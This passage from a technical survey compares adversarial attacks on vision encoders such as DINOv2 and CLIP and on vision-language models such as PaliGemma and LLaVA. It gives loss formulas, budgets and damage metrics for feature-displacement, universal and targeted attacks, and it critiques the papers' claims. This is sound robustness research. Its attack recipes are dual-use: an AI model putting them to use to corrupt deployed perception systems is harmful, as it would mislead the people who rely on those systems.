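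The four attacks differ in several settings besides the loss, which is another reason to be careful when comparing papers. The first two use PGD, and the last two use variants of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel. Hu and colleagues show sign steps in their pseudocode but report using Adam in their experiments.

| Attack | What it displaces | Measure | Steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
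| Kowalczuk and colleagues | Class token or patch tokens, by task | Euclidean distance | 20 of 2/255 | 8/255 |
| Pulfer and colleagues | Class token, patch tokens or both | Centred cosine | 50 of 0.0004 | 8/255, compared at 40 dB |
| Hu and colleagues | All tokens in all layers | Cosine for each token | 250, starting rate 0.5/255 | 8/255 |
| Silva and colleagues | Last layer's attention, the embedding or both | Dot product of attention weights; Euclidean distance | 250, starting rate 0.01 | 2/255 or 8/255 |

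### One pattern for every image

These attacks start over for each image and take 20 to 250 forward and backward passes through the encoder. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes one pattern $\delta$ in advance and reuses it across images. If the target is a classifier, labels can guide the search for $\delta$. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes AdvEncoder, which learns such a pattern for an encoder alone, without labels.

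AdvEncoder trains a second network, a generator $G$, which turns one fixed array of random noise $z$ into a pattern $\delta = G(z)$. Because $z$ never changes, the generator produces the same pattern for every image. Training adds this pattern to a batch of the attacker's own images, passes them through the frozen encoder, computes a loss and adjusts the generator's weights. After each update it clips the pattern to 10/255. The loss has three parts. The first, with $S$ for cosine similarity and $\tau$ for a fixed scale, is

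$$L_{\text{adv}} = \log\frac{e^{S(f(x_i+\delta),\,f(x_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{j\neq i}e^{S(f(x_i+\delta),\,f(x_j))/\tau}}$$

This is essentially SimCLR's contrastive loss with the sign reversed, so training pushes the altered image's representation away from that of its clean version and towards those of other images. That partly makes up for the missing labels, because an image whose representation resembles a different picture's will probably get a different prediction from the head too.

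The second part of the loss encourages changes to fine detail. A filter $H$ keeps only the high frequencies of an image, meaning edges and texture, and the loss falls as $\|H(x+\delta) - H(x)\|_2$ grows. Zhou and colleagues reason that networks depend heavily on texture. Frequency filters are normally linear, so for an added pattern $H(x+\delta) - H(x) = H(\delta)$, which doesn't depend on the image $x$. The term therefore favours patterns made of fine texture but can't carry information about what is in a picture, so Zhou and colleagues are too generous when they compare its role to that of labels. It may still help, since encoders can be very sensitive to such patterns, and the attack was weaker without it in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The third part keeps the overall change small.

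The same generator can produce a patch, a visible square that replaces 3% of the image. Zhou and colleagues put it in the bottom right corner. The limit on each colour value does not apply to a patch, and a patch is easier to use on physical objects.

The attacker's images don't have to resemble the encoder's training data or the victim's data. Zhou and colleagues usually used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, to attack encoders trained on ImageNet. They tested encoders trained with 14 different methods, all using ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. Against the ImageNet encoders, the added pattern had an average success rate of 67% to 83%, depending on the training method.

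The researchers also compared AdvEncoder with older universal attacks, which they gave a complete classifier instead of only an encoder. On a DINO encoder with STL10 photographs, AdvEncoder succeeded on 62% of the images and the best older attack on 47%. On SimCLR, AdvEncoder led by only two percentage points. None of these encoders is a vision transformer or close to DINOv2 in scale.

Zhou and colleagues' maps of the feature space show the altered images gathered in a cluster of their own, away from all the normal ones. The pattern thus moves different pictures to roughly the same place, but the attacker doesn't choose where. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, let the attacker choose. The attacker picks a "threat image" $x_t$, and a generator learns to give other images the same features:

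$$L = 2\,\|f(x') - f(x_t)\|_2 + \|x' - x\|_2,\qquad x' = x + G(x)$$

If the altered image's features match those of the threat image, any head on the encoder must produce the same output for both. The attacker doesn't need to know that output or even what categories the head uses.

This control means the attack is no longer universal, because the generator now takes the image as input and produces a different change for each one. Lei and colleagues argue that a single shared pattern cannot bring very different pictures to one chosen point and stay hard to see. Like AdvEncoder, their method can still attack a new image with a single pass through the trained generator and no gradient steps.

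Lei and colleagues tested ten encoders, again using ResNet-18, each trained on CIFAR-10 with a different method. They counted an attack as a success only if the head gave the altered image the same class as the threat image. When the attacker's and victim's images came from the same dataset, the average success rate over the ten encoders was between 95% and 100%. The average was lowest, at 61%, when the generator was trained on CIFAR-10 and the victim was classifying photographs of animals. Individual rates then ranged from 21% for MoCo v3 to 98% for SupCon, a contrastive method that uses labels.

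Lei and colleagues present their attack as the first targeted attack on pre-trained encoders, but Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley had already steered CLIP's features towards chosen text vectors in 2023. Lei and colleagues add a generator that steers features for ordinary photographs in one pass, on image-only encoders. They have shown it to work only on small encoders trained on tiny pictures, and the drop to 61% suggests that the generator depends on the images it was trained on.

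## How is the damage measured?

Researchers measure an attack's effect either as displacement of the features at the encoder's output or as loss of task performance at the head's output. They can compute displacement for any encoder and any set of images, because it requires neither labels nor a head. Users of the encoder notice the loss of task performance. A larger displacement often comes with a larger loss of performance, but not always.

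The usual measures of displacement are cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, which the attacks also use as losses. For vectors of length one they carry the same information, because

$$\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

For features of length 1, a cosine of 0 means a distance of 1.41, and a cosine of −1 means a distance of 2. When features vary in length, as DINOv2's do, cosine and distance can disagree. Raw distances are also hard to compare between encoders, because multiplying all of an encoder's features by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten makes every distance ten times as large without changing any answer.

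### Task scores

For classification the score is accuracy, the share of images that get the correct class.

Segmentation studies use mean intersection over union (mIoU). The score for each category is the number of pixels that the head's prediction and the correct region share, divided by the number that at least one of them covers. If a dog covers 100 pixels and the head marks 100 pixels as dog, 80 of them correctly, the two regions together cover 120 pixels and the score for "dog" is 80/120, or 67%. The mIoU is the average over all categories. It rarely reaches zero, even when the output is useless. PascalVOC has 20 kinds of object plus the background, so if background fills three quarters of the pixels, a head that labels every pixel as background scores 75% for that category and 0% for the other 20, which gives an mIoU of about 3.6%.

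In image retrieval, the system ranks a collection by similarity to a query image. For each correct image, one computes the share of images up to its rank that are correct. The query's score is the average of these shares. If the correct images are at ranks 1 and 4, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the score is 0.75. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average score over all queries.

Depth estimation has an error instead of a score, the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

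$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true depth at pixel $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted one. Squaring gives large errors more weight. A head that is wrong by one metre on a quarter of the pixels and exactly right on the rest has an RMSE of 0.5 metres, although its average error is only 0.25.

### Drops and success rates

A drop in a score can be absolute or relative, and papers don't always specify which. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one kind of blur reduces CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4%. Accuracy fell from 68.4% to 59.0%, a drop of 9.4 percentage points, or 13.7% of the original accuracy.

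The choice between measuring damage in points and as a percentage matters most when tasks have different scores before the attack. Pulfer and colleagues attacked DINOv2 ViT-S on a retrieval test with photographs of Oxford buildings. The mAP fell from 82.1 to 0.6 on easy queries and from 41.4 to 0.5 on hard ones. The drop in points was about twice as large on easy queries, but the attack destroyed about 99% of the performance in both cases.

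Relative drops can also mislead on tasks where guessing gets some answers right. Pulfer and colleagues' attack on PaliGemma lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions and from 76.9% to 41.6% on open-ended ones, which are relative drops of 21% and 46%. Guessing gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the open-ended ones. The attack therefore removed nearly the same share of the model's advantage over guessing on both types, 43% on yes-or-no questions and about 46% on open-ended ones.

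Some papers instead report an attack success rate, but they define it differently, so the same figure can mean different things. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), a study of attacks on vision-language models, defines it for classification as the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20% and no wrong answer becomes right, the success rate is 60/80, or 75%. Musso and colleagues use the same definition. Silva and colleagues report the share of images whose label changed. Lei and colleagues count only images that received the label of the attacker's chosen picture, which is a much harder test for an attack.

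### Relative efficiency

To compare attacks on features with task-specific attacks, Pulfer and colleagues define a relative efficiency:

$$\eta = 100\times\frac{P_{\text{agnostic}} - P_{\text{clean}}}{P_{\text{specific}} - P_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $P$ is the task's score without an attack, after an attack on the features (task-agnostic), or after a task-specific attack at the same distortion. An efficiency of 0% means no effect, and 100% means as much damage as the task-specific attack. The class-token attack on DINOv2 ViT-S lowered the segmentation score from 81.4 to 19.2, while the task-specific attack lowered it to 9.2, so

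$$\eta = 100\times\frac{81.4 - 19.2}{81.4 - 9.2} = 100\times\frac{62.2}{72.2} \approx 86\%$$

The formula also works for depth error, which rises under attack, because the numerator and denominator then change sign together.

The efficiency depends on how good the task-specific attack is. Elsewhere in the same paper, Pulfer and colleagues give a score of 11.8 instead of 9.2 for what appears to be the same task-specific attack, which would raise the efficiency to 89%. On ViT-B, the patch-token attack reached 102%, with a segmentation score of 7.5 against 8.9 for the task-specific attack. A perfect task-specific attack would do at least as much damage as any other, because an attacker who knows the head could submit the image that the other attack found. The 102% therefore shows that the task-specific attack missed the worst case, and an efficiency of 100% only means doing as much damage as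 one particular attack.

### Converting between budgets

Pulfer and colleagues compare attacks at equal PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which measures in decibels how much an image has changed. If $d$ is the root-mean-square change over all colour values, in brightness steps out of 255, then

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{d}$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and every 6 dB halves $d$. At 40 dB, $d$ is 255/100, or 2.55 steps. (The printed formula in the paper uses a peak of 255 with pixel values between 0 and 1. Taken literally, no change could bring the PSNR below 48 dB, so they must have computed it on the scale from 0 to 255.)

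The lowest PSNR that a limit such as 8/255 allows is the one for an attack that moves every colour value all the way to the limit:

| Limit for each value | Lowest possible PSNR | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1 dB | Silva and colleagues, in some tests |
| 3/255 | 38.6 dB | Belousov and colleagues |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | Kowalczuk and colleagues; Hu and colleagues; Musso and colleagues |
| 10/255 | 28.1 dB | Zhou and colleagues |
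| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | The cited attack on OpenVLA |

Attacks usually change some values by less than the limit, so the actual PSNR is higher. Belousov and colleagues report about 40 dB for their limit of 3/255.

Results at "8/255" and at "40 dB" can't be compared directly, because the 8/255 limit permits a typical change up to three times as large. Larger changes can do much more damage. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked PaliGemma's image encoder, the CIDEr score of the model's captions (here multiplied by 100) fell from 131 to 33 at 45 dB and to 3.6 at the looser limit of 35 dB. Meeting one kind of limit also doesn't guarantee meeting the other. Changing one colour value in a hundred by 25.5 steps and leaving the rest alone gives exactly 40 dB, but far exceeds a limit of 8/255.

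### Why a large displacement can be harmless

A linear head gives each class $c$ a score $s_c = w_c\cdot z + b_c$ and picks the class with the highest. Suppose it correctly picks class $y$, and an attack then shifts the features from $z$ to $z + r$. Another class $j$ overtakes $y$ only if the shift adds more to its score than the lead that $y$ had:

$$(w_j - w_y)\cdot r > s_y - s_j$$

Dividing both sides by the length of $w_j - w_y$ gives

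$$\frac{(w_j - w_y)\cdot r}{\|w_j - w_y\|} > \frac{s_y - s_j}{\|w_j - w_y\|}$$

The left side is the component of the shift along the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. A shift perpendicular to this difference does not change which of the two classes scores higher. The right side is the margin, the distance from the clean features to the boundary between the two classes.

For example, take two features and two classes, with $w_{\text{cat}} = (1, 2)$, $w_{\text{dog}} = (-1, 2)$ and no offsets $b_c$. A photograph of a cat has the features $(1, 3)$. The scores are 7 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", the weight vectors differ by a vector of length 2, and the margin is 2/2 = 1. Two attacks move the features like this:

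| | Features | Distance moved | Cosine with original | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (1, 3) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Attack A | (1, −7) | 10 | −0.89 | −13 | −15 |
| Attack B | (−0.5, 3) | 1.5 | 0.88 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Attack A moves the features almost seven times as far as attack B and nearly reverses their direction, but the answer is still "cat" because the second feature adds the same amount to both scores. Attack B moves only the first feature, but this exceeds the margin by 0.5 and changes the answer to "dog". Attack A therefore looks more damaging by both measures of displacement, although only attack B changes the answer.

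Real heads allow even more harmless movement, because a 20-class head on 384 features ignores most directions. Only about 5% of the squared length of a random shift would lie in directions that affect the label. Attacks on features don't shift them randomly, but the attacker doesn't know which directions a particular head uses.

In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) turn the argument into a guarantee. If the largest shift an attacker can cause in the features is smaller than the margin to every other class, the attacker cannot change the label. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a larger shift may not move the features toward another class. They tested it with an encoder hardened on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and a linear head for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Only 13.4%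 of the images met the condition, but 42.2% kept the correct label under attack. So for about two thirds of the images that kept the correct label, the attack failed even though the features could move further than the margin.

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) uses the same condition for speech encoders. It treats movement and margin separately, training the encoder to reduce movement and refining the head to increase the margin.

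Nern and colleagues measured displacement without labels, by averaging the largest shift found for each image. For an encoder hardened on ImageNet, larger displacement went with lower accuracy under attack. The average shift was 2.75 on landscape and street photographs, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on small pictures of clothes, and accuracy under attack was 85.3%, 16% and 0% respectively. But an encoder hardened on CIFAR-100 had an average shift of only 1.05 on the landscape and street photographs and still lost 22 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 6 for the ImageNet encoder. The two encoders' raw displacements are not comparable because their feature scales, margins and possibly attack budgets differ.

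*PASA-KV* (2026) finds a similarly loose connection in a model that controls robots from camera images. Across the model's 30 layers, how far an attack moved a layer's internal vectors correlated with how much it harmed the robot's behaviour at 0.32 for one kind of vector and 0.53 for another. The paper's explanation, which also applies to a linear head, is that the part of the model that generates actions may barely use what has changed. DeACL, a method for hardening encoders, is another real case of the margin argument.

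### Attacks give only a lower bound

Any measure of damage reflects only the attack that was tested. A better attack within the same budget may do more damage, so low measured damage is poor evidence that an encoder is secure.

Belousov and colleagues found an extreme example while testing a defence that reduces images to a few brightness levels. They adapted an attack called SIA, which averages gradients over several randomly transformed copies of the image, so that it also reduced the image to a few levels during the search. Without any defence, DINOv2 ViT-S classified 94.89% of the clean images correctly and 0.39% after ordinary SIA. With the same encoder and budget, accuracy was 91.61% when the adapted attack reduced the levels at every step. Belousov and colleagues attribute the adapted attack's failure to over-constrained gradients. A researcher who had run only this version might have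 concluded that DINOv2 was almost immune.

The ranking of attacks also depends on whether the model is defended. Without a defence, PGD lowered the segmentation score from 79.3 to 10.5, while SIA lowered it only to 21.3. But against most of the defences, SIA was the strongest of the three attacks that Belousov and colleagues tried, because its changes to the image are designed to survive image processing.

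Measured displacement has the same limitation. The guarantee from Nern and colleagues requires the largest shift, but a gradient search finds a large shift that may not be the largest. An image can therefore appear to meet the guarantee's condition because the search missed a worse change. In their tests, every image that appeared to meet the condition kept its label, which is reassuring but does not prove that such images always will.

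### Does alignment with a target mean anything?

Studies of targeted attacks on CLIP often pull an image's features towards the text vector for a chosen word, then report the resulting cosine similarity as evidence of success. The attack directly optimises this similarity, as computed by the encoder under attack, so it rises whether or not any other model would recognise the target in the image.

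Yang and Zhou tested how informative the score is in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, published in October 2026. They attacked six encoders, namely ordinary CLIP, SigLIP and four versions of CLIP hardened by training on attacked images (FARE, TeCoA, PMG and TRADES). Each attack used 20 steps to move the features of a photograph from a 100-class subset of ImageNet towards the text vector of a wrong class and away from that of the correct one. They used attack budgets of 4/255, 16/255 and 64/255, with 300 image-target pairs for each encoder and budget.

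They recorded two scores. Victim-space target similarity is the cosine between the attacked image and the target text, according to the encoder under attack. Independent target evidence comes from a judge outside the CLIP family, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. If $z_c$ is the judge's score for class $c$, the lead of target class $a$ over the other classes is

$$m_a(x) = z_a - \log\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{c\neq a} e^{z_c}\Big)$$

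The evidence is the rise in this lead from the clean image to the attacked one, minus the average rise for 16 randomly chosen wrong classes. The subtraction matters because an attack that only disrupts the judge's output could produce a rise for many classes at once. To calibrate the scale, Yang and Zhou blended photographs half and half with real pictures of the target class, which gave a reference level of 5.37. A repeat with other images gave 4.65.

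The results at 64/255, a budget large enough to be plainly visible, were:

| Encoder attacked | Similarity to target | Independent evidence | Target in judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.49 | 0.66 | 2% |
| FARE | 0.38 | 3.29 | 18% |
| TeCoA | 0.32 | 4.98 | 27% |
| PMG | 0.32 | 4.90 | 26% |
| TRADES | 0.32 | 4.30 | 21% |
| SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1% |

Ordinary CLIP had the highest similarity but almost no independent evidence. The hardened encoders had lower similarity and much more evidence, though none reached the reference level of 5.37. The results for TeCoA and PMG are undecided because they came close to that level, which is itself uncertain.

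Before comparing the six encoders, Yang and Zhou predicted that those with higher similarity would show less evidence. The prediction failed because SigLIP came last on both scores, which made the rank correlation +0.03 instead of negative. Without SigLIP, the correlation in the table would be −0.7, but a result that depends on one encoder out of six is too fragile to support a rule in either direction.

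Within a single hardened encoder, images that gained more similarity also tended to gain more evidence, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. Ordinary CLIP showed no such correlation. In a separate test of stronger optimisation on ordinary CLIP at 64/255, a 100-step PGD attack raised the similarity from 0.49 to 0.63, but the evidence fell from 0.75 to 0.61.

The similarity score can still be useful to an attacker. A classifier that compares CLIP's image vector with its text vectors relies on the same score that the attack raises, so the attack can fool it even if no other model detects the target. The score is poor evidence only for the stronger claim that the image now contains the target's content.

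### Displacement under ordinary edits

Liu and colleagues measure displacement for changes that nobody designed to do harm, such as JPEG compression, blur and noise. They take several versions of one image, from the original to a strongly edited one, scale all the embeddings to length one and measure how widely they spread. If $V$ is the set of these embeddings, the three metrics are

$$R_{\cos} = \frac{1-\min_{u,v\in V}\cos(u,v)}{2},\qquad R_{\text{euc}} = \frac{\max_{u,v\in V}\|u-v\|}{2},\qquad R_{\text{ball}} = \min_{c}\max_{u\in V}\|u-c\|$$

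The first two measures, $R_{\cos}$ and $R_{\text{euc}}$, use only the most distant pair of embeddings, and $R_{\text{euc}}$ is the square root of $R_{\cos}$. The third, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. All three are zero if editing changes nothing. They differ when the embeddings spread evenly in all directions, which Liu and colleagues regard as the worst case and want to score as 1. For three embeddings at 120 degrees to one another, $R_{\cos}$ is 0.75, $R_{\text{euc}}$ is 0.87 and DivergenceRadius is 1.

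One study tested four CLIP encoders and two DINOv2 encoders with nine kinds of image edit. The edits changed the representations of vision transformers less than those of ResNets of similar size. Neither CLIP nor DINOv2 was consistently more stable. At ViT-L size, the average radius on ImageNet under JPEG compression was 0.084 for CLIP and 0.038 for DINOv2, but under defocus blur it was 0.108 for CLIP and 0.146 for DINOv2. Representations generally changed more in larger CLIP models than in smaller ones, but less in the larger DINOv2 model than in the smaller one.

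Liu and colleagues call the encoders generally non-robust, which seems harsh. If the radius for an image is 0.146, any two of its versions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, whereas Pulfer and colleagues' class-token attack on DINOv2 lowered the similarity to −0.8. The edits do reduce accuracy somewhat. The largest loss was 12.7 percentage points, for CLIP on photographs of food with simulated frost.

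In these tests, displacement predicted damage well. Across the nine edits, the correlation between the average radius and the loss of accuracy was between 0.89 and 0.94, depending on the classifier and dataset. One exception was on ImageNet, where defocus blur moved CLIP's embeddings the most but glass blur reduced accuracy more. The correlation is probably high because the edits are ordinary. Ordinary edits should not systematically favour directions that affect a head's output over those that don't, or the reverse, so on average a longer shift also means more movement towards a class boundary. An attacker can choose the direction, so displacement does not reliably predict the damage from an attack.

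A small displacement does not show that a model's embeddings are good, even for ordinary edits. Liu and colleagues retrained CLIP to give an image and its compressed version similar embeddings. When this was the only training goal, the radius fell to 0.01, but accuracy fell from 68.4% to 0.16%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. When they also trained CLIP to keep the embeddings of unedited images close to their original values, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 68.0%.

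## How much damage does one attack do to different tasks?

Pulfer and colleagues tested how far the damage from one attack spreads by giving each altered image to both a classification head and a segmentation head. They trained these linear heads on PascalVOC photographs and tested two DINOv2 encoders, both frozen. Some attacks displaced the encoder's features without using a head, and others used one of the two heads. All attacks had the same distortion, 40 dB. The table gives accuracy in per cent for classification and mIoU out of 100 for segmentation.

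| Attack | ViT-S classification | ViT-S segmentation | ViT-B classification | ViT-B segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| On the patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| On the class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Through the classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Through the segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

On ViT-S, the strongest attack on each task goes through that task's head, but the patch-token attack comes within 2.4 points of it on both tasks. The segmentation attack does much less damage outside its own task, leaving 40.6% of the photographs correctly classified. An attacker who doesn't know the task can therefore do nearly as much damage by attacking the patch tokens, without risking the large loss that can come from guessing the wrong task.

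Pulfer and colleagues conclude that task-specific attacks have limited effect on other tasks, but only the results for the segmentation attack clearly support this. The classification attack also lowers the segmentation score to 19.8 on ViT-S and 14.1 on ViT-B. On ViT-B, it damages both tasks more than the class-token attack does. Leaving out the head isn't enough to make an attack damage many tasks, and the choice of tokens seems to matter at least as much.

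The segmentation score of 19.8 probably overstates the damage from the classification attack. In the six example photographs that Pulfer and colleagues show, this attack leaves the outlines of most objects nearly unchanged and changes only their categories. A bus with a perfect outline but the label "train" adds nothing to the score for "bus". The damage would be smaller for an application that only needs to know where the objects are. In three of the same six examples, the segmentation attack leaves the classifier's answer unchanged.

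The margin argument may explain why the segmentation attack is so narrow. An attack through a head gains only by moving features in directions that affect that head's output, and those directions may not matter to another head. An attack on the features themselves doesn't have this restriction, so it moves them in whichever directions they are easiest to change.

Small differences in the table mean little. Pulfer and colleagues may have used a PascalVOC test set of only 763 photographs, and if so, the 0.1% is a single photograph. That size fits the classification percentages that Belousov and colleagues, from the same laboratory, report for PascalVOC.

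With a larger budget, the segmentation score falls further. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran EmbedAttack at 8/255, which permits a typical change about three times as large as 40 dB does. They displaced the class token to attack classification and the patch tokens to attack segmentation, so the two tasks were tested on separately altered images. All heads are linear, and the scores are again out of 100.

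| Dataset | DINOv2 ViT-S | DINOv2 ViT-B | DINO ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classification | 94 → 1 | 98 → 4 | 94 → 1 |
| CIFAR-100, classification | 82 → 0 | 86 → 0 | 76 → 0 |
| STL10, classification | 98 → 6 | 99 → 20 | 98 → 0 |
| ADE20K, segmentation | 42 → 1 | 45 → 0 | 27 → 1 |
| Cityscapes, segmentation | 65 → 2 | 68 → 3 | 45 → 6 |
| PascalVOC, segmentation | 83 → 0 | 83 → 0 | 56 → 6 |

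In tests by Kowalczuk and colleagues, segmentation scores fell to 0 or close to it for every standard encoder. They write that every score fell to 0, but their results show 6 for DINO on two datasets. On most of these tests, EmbedAttack did as much damage as SegPGD, an attack designed for segmentation.

DINOv2's scores of zero on PascalVOC are below the few points it would get by labelling every pixel as background, so the head gets even the background wrong. DINOv2 ViT-S kept 11.6 points on the same dataset in the 40 dB test. The larger attack budget is the most obvious reason for the difference, but the heads and attack settings also differ.

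### Depth

Depth estimation seems to hold up better than segmentation under EmbedAttack. On the indoor photographs of NYU-Depth, EmbedAttack raised the error of DINOv2 ViT-S from 0.49 to 1.54 metres, while DepthPGD, an attack through the depth head with the same budget, raised it to 2.60. The gap between the two attacks was larger for DINOv2 ViT-B, whose error rose from 0.46 to 1.29 under EmbedAttack and 2.74 under DepthPGD. It was smaller for DINO, whose error rose from 0.61 to 1.28 and 1.79 respectively. By the relative-efficiency formula, EmbedAttack did 50% as much damage as DepthPGD to DINOv2 ViT-S, 36% to DINOv2 ViT-B and 57% to DINO, compared with roughly 100% for segmentation.

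Kowalczuk and colleagues don't explain the difference, but one possible cause is the choice of tokens. The depth head takes each patch token joined to the class token, while EmbedAttack's loss here maximises only the displacement of the patch tokens. The class token moves as a side effect, because the layers mix information between tokens. DepthPGD works through the depth head, so it can use both kinds of token.

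The error measure probably matters more. A segmentation score can't fall below 0, so two strong attacks can get about the same score. Depth error has no such limit, and a head without useful information can still predict a plausible average depth for a room. When Belousov and colleagues reduced images to grey dots that DINOv2 ViT-S could barely use (5% classification accuracy), the depth error on NYU-Depth was 1.85 metres. The two papers use different heads, but their errors on clean images are close (0.55 and 0.49). By this comparison, an error of 1.54 means that EmbedAttack destroys much of the depth information. DepthPGD increases the error further by pushing the predicted depths towards extreme values.

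A better depth attack widens the gap. Belousov and colleagues reached an RMSE of 6.41 metres on ViT-S with a budget of 3/255, less than half of DepthPGD's budget. Their attack maximises the RMSE directly, whereas DepthPGD maximises a training loss that compares the logarithms of depths. Predicting a depth near zero makes the logarithmic loss very large, but the error in metres is at most the true distance, which is a few metres indoors. An attack can raise the RMSE more by making the model predict distances that are far too large.

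### Retrieval and model size

Image retrieval has no trained head in these tests. The system ranks images by how similar their features are, so displacing the features changes the ranking directly, and the damage should be severe. Pulfer and colleagues tested four sizes of DINOv2 on Revisited Oxford, a collection of photographs of Oxford buildings, again at 40 dB. The table shows the mAP before and after the attack.

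| Encoder | Easy queries | Medium queries | Hard queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 82.1 → 0.6 | 67.3 → 1.1 | 41.4 → 0.5 |
| ViT-B | 85.7 → 1.6 | 71.7 → 2.0 | 49.4 → 0.8 |
| ViT-L | 87.9 → 1.0 | 74.4 → 1.9 | 53.1 → 1.3 |
| ViT-G | 85.2 → 7.4 | 72.9 → 7.5 | 52.3 → 4.2 |

The giant model keeps more of its performance than the others, which Pulfer and colleagues take as evidence that size helps, but the attack still removes 91% of its score on easy queries. The three smaller models show no trend, although ViT-L has 14 times as many weights as ViT-S. Belousov and colleagues repeated the test on these three sizes at 3/255. PGD lowered their easy scores from 84.5, 88.2 and 88.9 to 0.46 in all three cases. SIA left scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.6, which rise with size but are too small to matter to a user.

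So the only evidence that size helps comes from the giant model, which was also trained differently. Meta trained it directly and then distilled the smaller ones from it, so the training procedure could explain the difference as easily as the number of weights. The attack may also have been too weak for the giant model, because Pulfer and colleagues used 50 small steps for every model and a deeper network may need more to reach the same displacement. They suggest elsewhere in the paper that smaller models are easier to attack because their features have fewer dimensions. However, ViT-L's features have more dimensions than ViT-B's (1,024 against 768), and ViT-L loses slightly more on easy queries in the retrieval results.

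### Zero-shot classification and segmentation on request

CLIP can classify images without a trained head. The user writes a short text for each category, and CLIP picks the text whose vector is most similar to the image's. Pulfer and colleagues attacked CLIP's image encoder at 40 dB on ImageNetV2, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy fell from 55.95% to 0.03%, and the share of photographs with the correct category among the five most similar texts fell from 83.39% to 0.21%.

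Both results are below chance, since random guessing would give 0.1% and 0.5%. This is probably because the correct text is closer to the original image vector than the other texts are, so lowering the cosine similarity with the original features also lowers the similarity to the correct text. The correct category then ends up near the bottom of the list instead of at a random place.

Pulfer and colleagues also attacked SAM, Meta's model for outlining whatever object a user points to. They displaced the patch tokens of its ViT-H encoder, without using the parts that process the user's click and draw the mask. In their example pictures, the same click or box produces a clearly wrong mask after the attack. They report no score, so it is unclear how often the attack succeeds on SAM.

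### Captions and questions

A language model used as a head to describe pictures has billions of weights, far more than a linear layer, so it might compensate for some damage to the features. Pulfer and colleagues tested this with PaliGemma by displacing the output of its SigLIP encoder, without using the language model in the attack. The first three rows of the table below are for captions of COCO photographs, and the last three give accuracy in per cent on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs.

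| Measure | No attack | 45 dB | 40 dB | 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 131.4 | 33.0 | 16.4 | 3.6 |
| BLEU-4 | 29.6 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| METEOR | 30.3 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 9.7 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 95.9 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 67.5 |
| Counting questions | 72.5 | 50.6 | 38.7 | 25.6 |
| Other questions | 76.9 | 53.4 | 41.6 | 28.5 |

At 40 dB the captions were mostly wrong or empty. For a photograph of three dogs sniffing near a fire hydrant, PaliGemma described a cat eating a dead mouse, and for two black swans on a pond it mentioned only "some objects on the surface". CIDEr and BLEU-4 fell by nearly 90%, but METEOR fell by only 55%. All three metrics compare the model's caption with human-written ones. METEOR counts individual matching words, and even a wrong caption shares words like "a" and "on" with the right one. BLEU-4 also counts matching sequences of up to four words, and CIDEr gives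 little weight to words that appear in most captions, so their larger drops are closer to what a reader would notice.

Yes-or-no accuracy has a high floor because blind guesses are right about half the time. The floor is probably somewhat above 50%, since the wording of a question often hints at the answer.

Belousov and colleagues also got a worse result than the 76.0% on the same type of question. At 3/255, again roughly 40 dB, they got 71.0% with SIA and 82.4% with PGD. On undefended DINOv2 models, PGD was the stronger attack. There the attack maximised the loss of the task itself or, for retrieval, the displacement that determines the ranking. On PaliGemma, both attacks maximise displacement at the encoder, while the score depends on how the language model uses the encoder's output. Perhaps SIA disturbs features that the language model relies on more.

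*VEAttack* repeats the experiment with the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA-1.5-7B and compares the encoder attack with attacks computed through the whole model for one task at a time. The whole-model attacks use APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The results are for 500 images and a budget of 4/255. OK-VQA is a set of questions that require outside knowledge.

| Attack computed for | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (%) | OK-VQA (%) |
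|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| Captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| Encoder's patch tokens only | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

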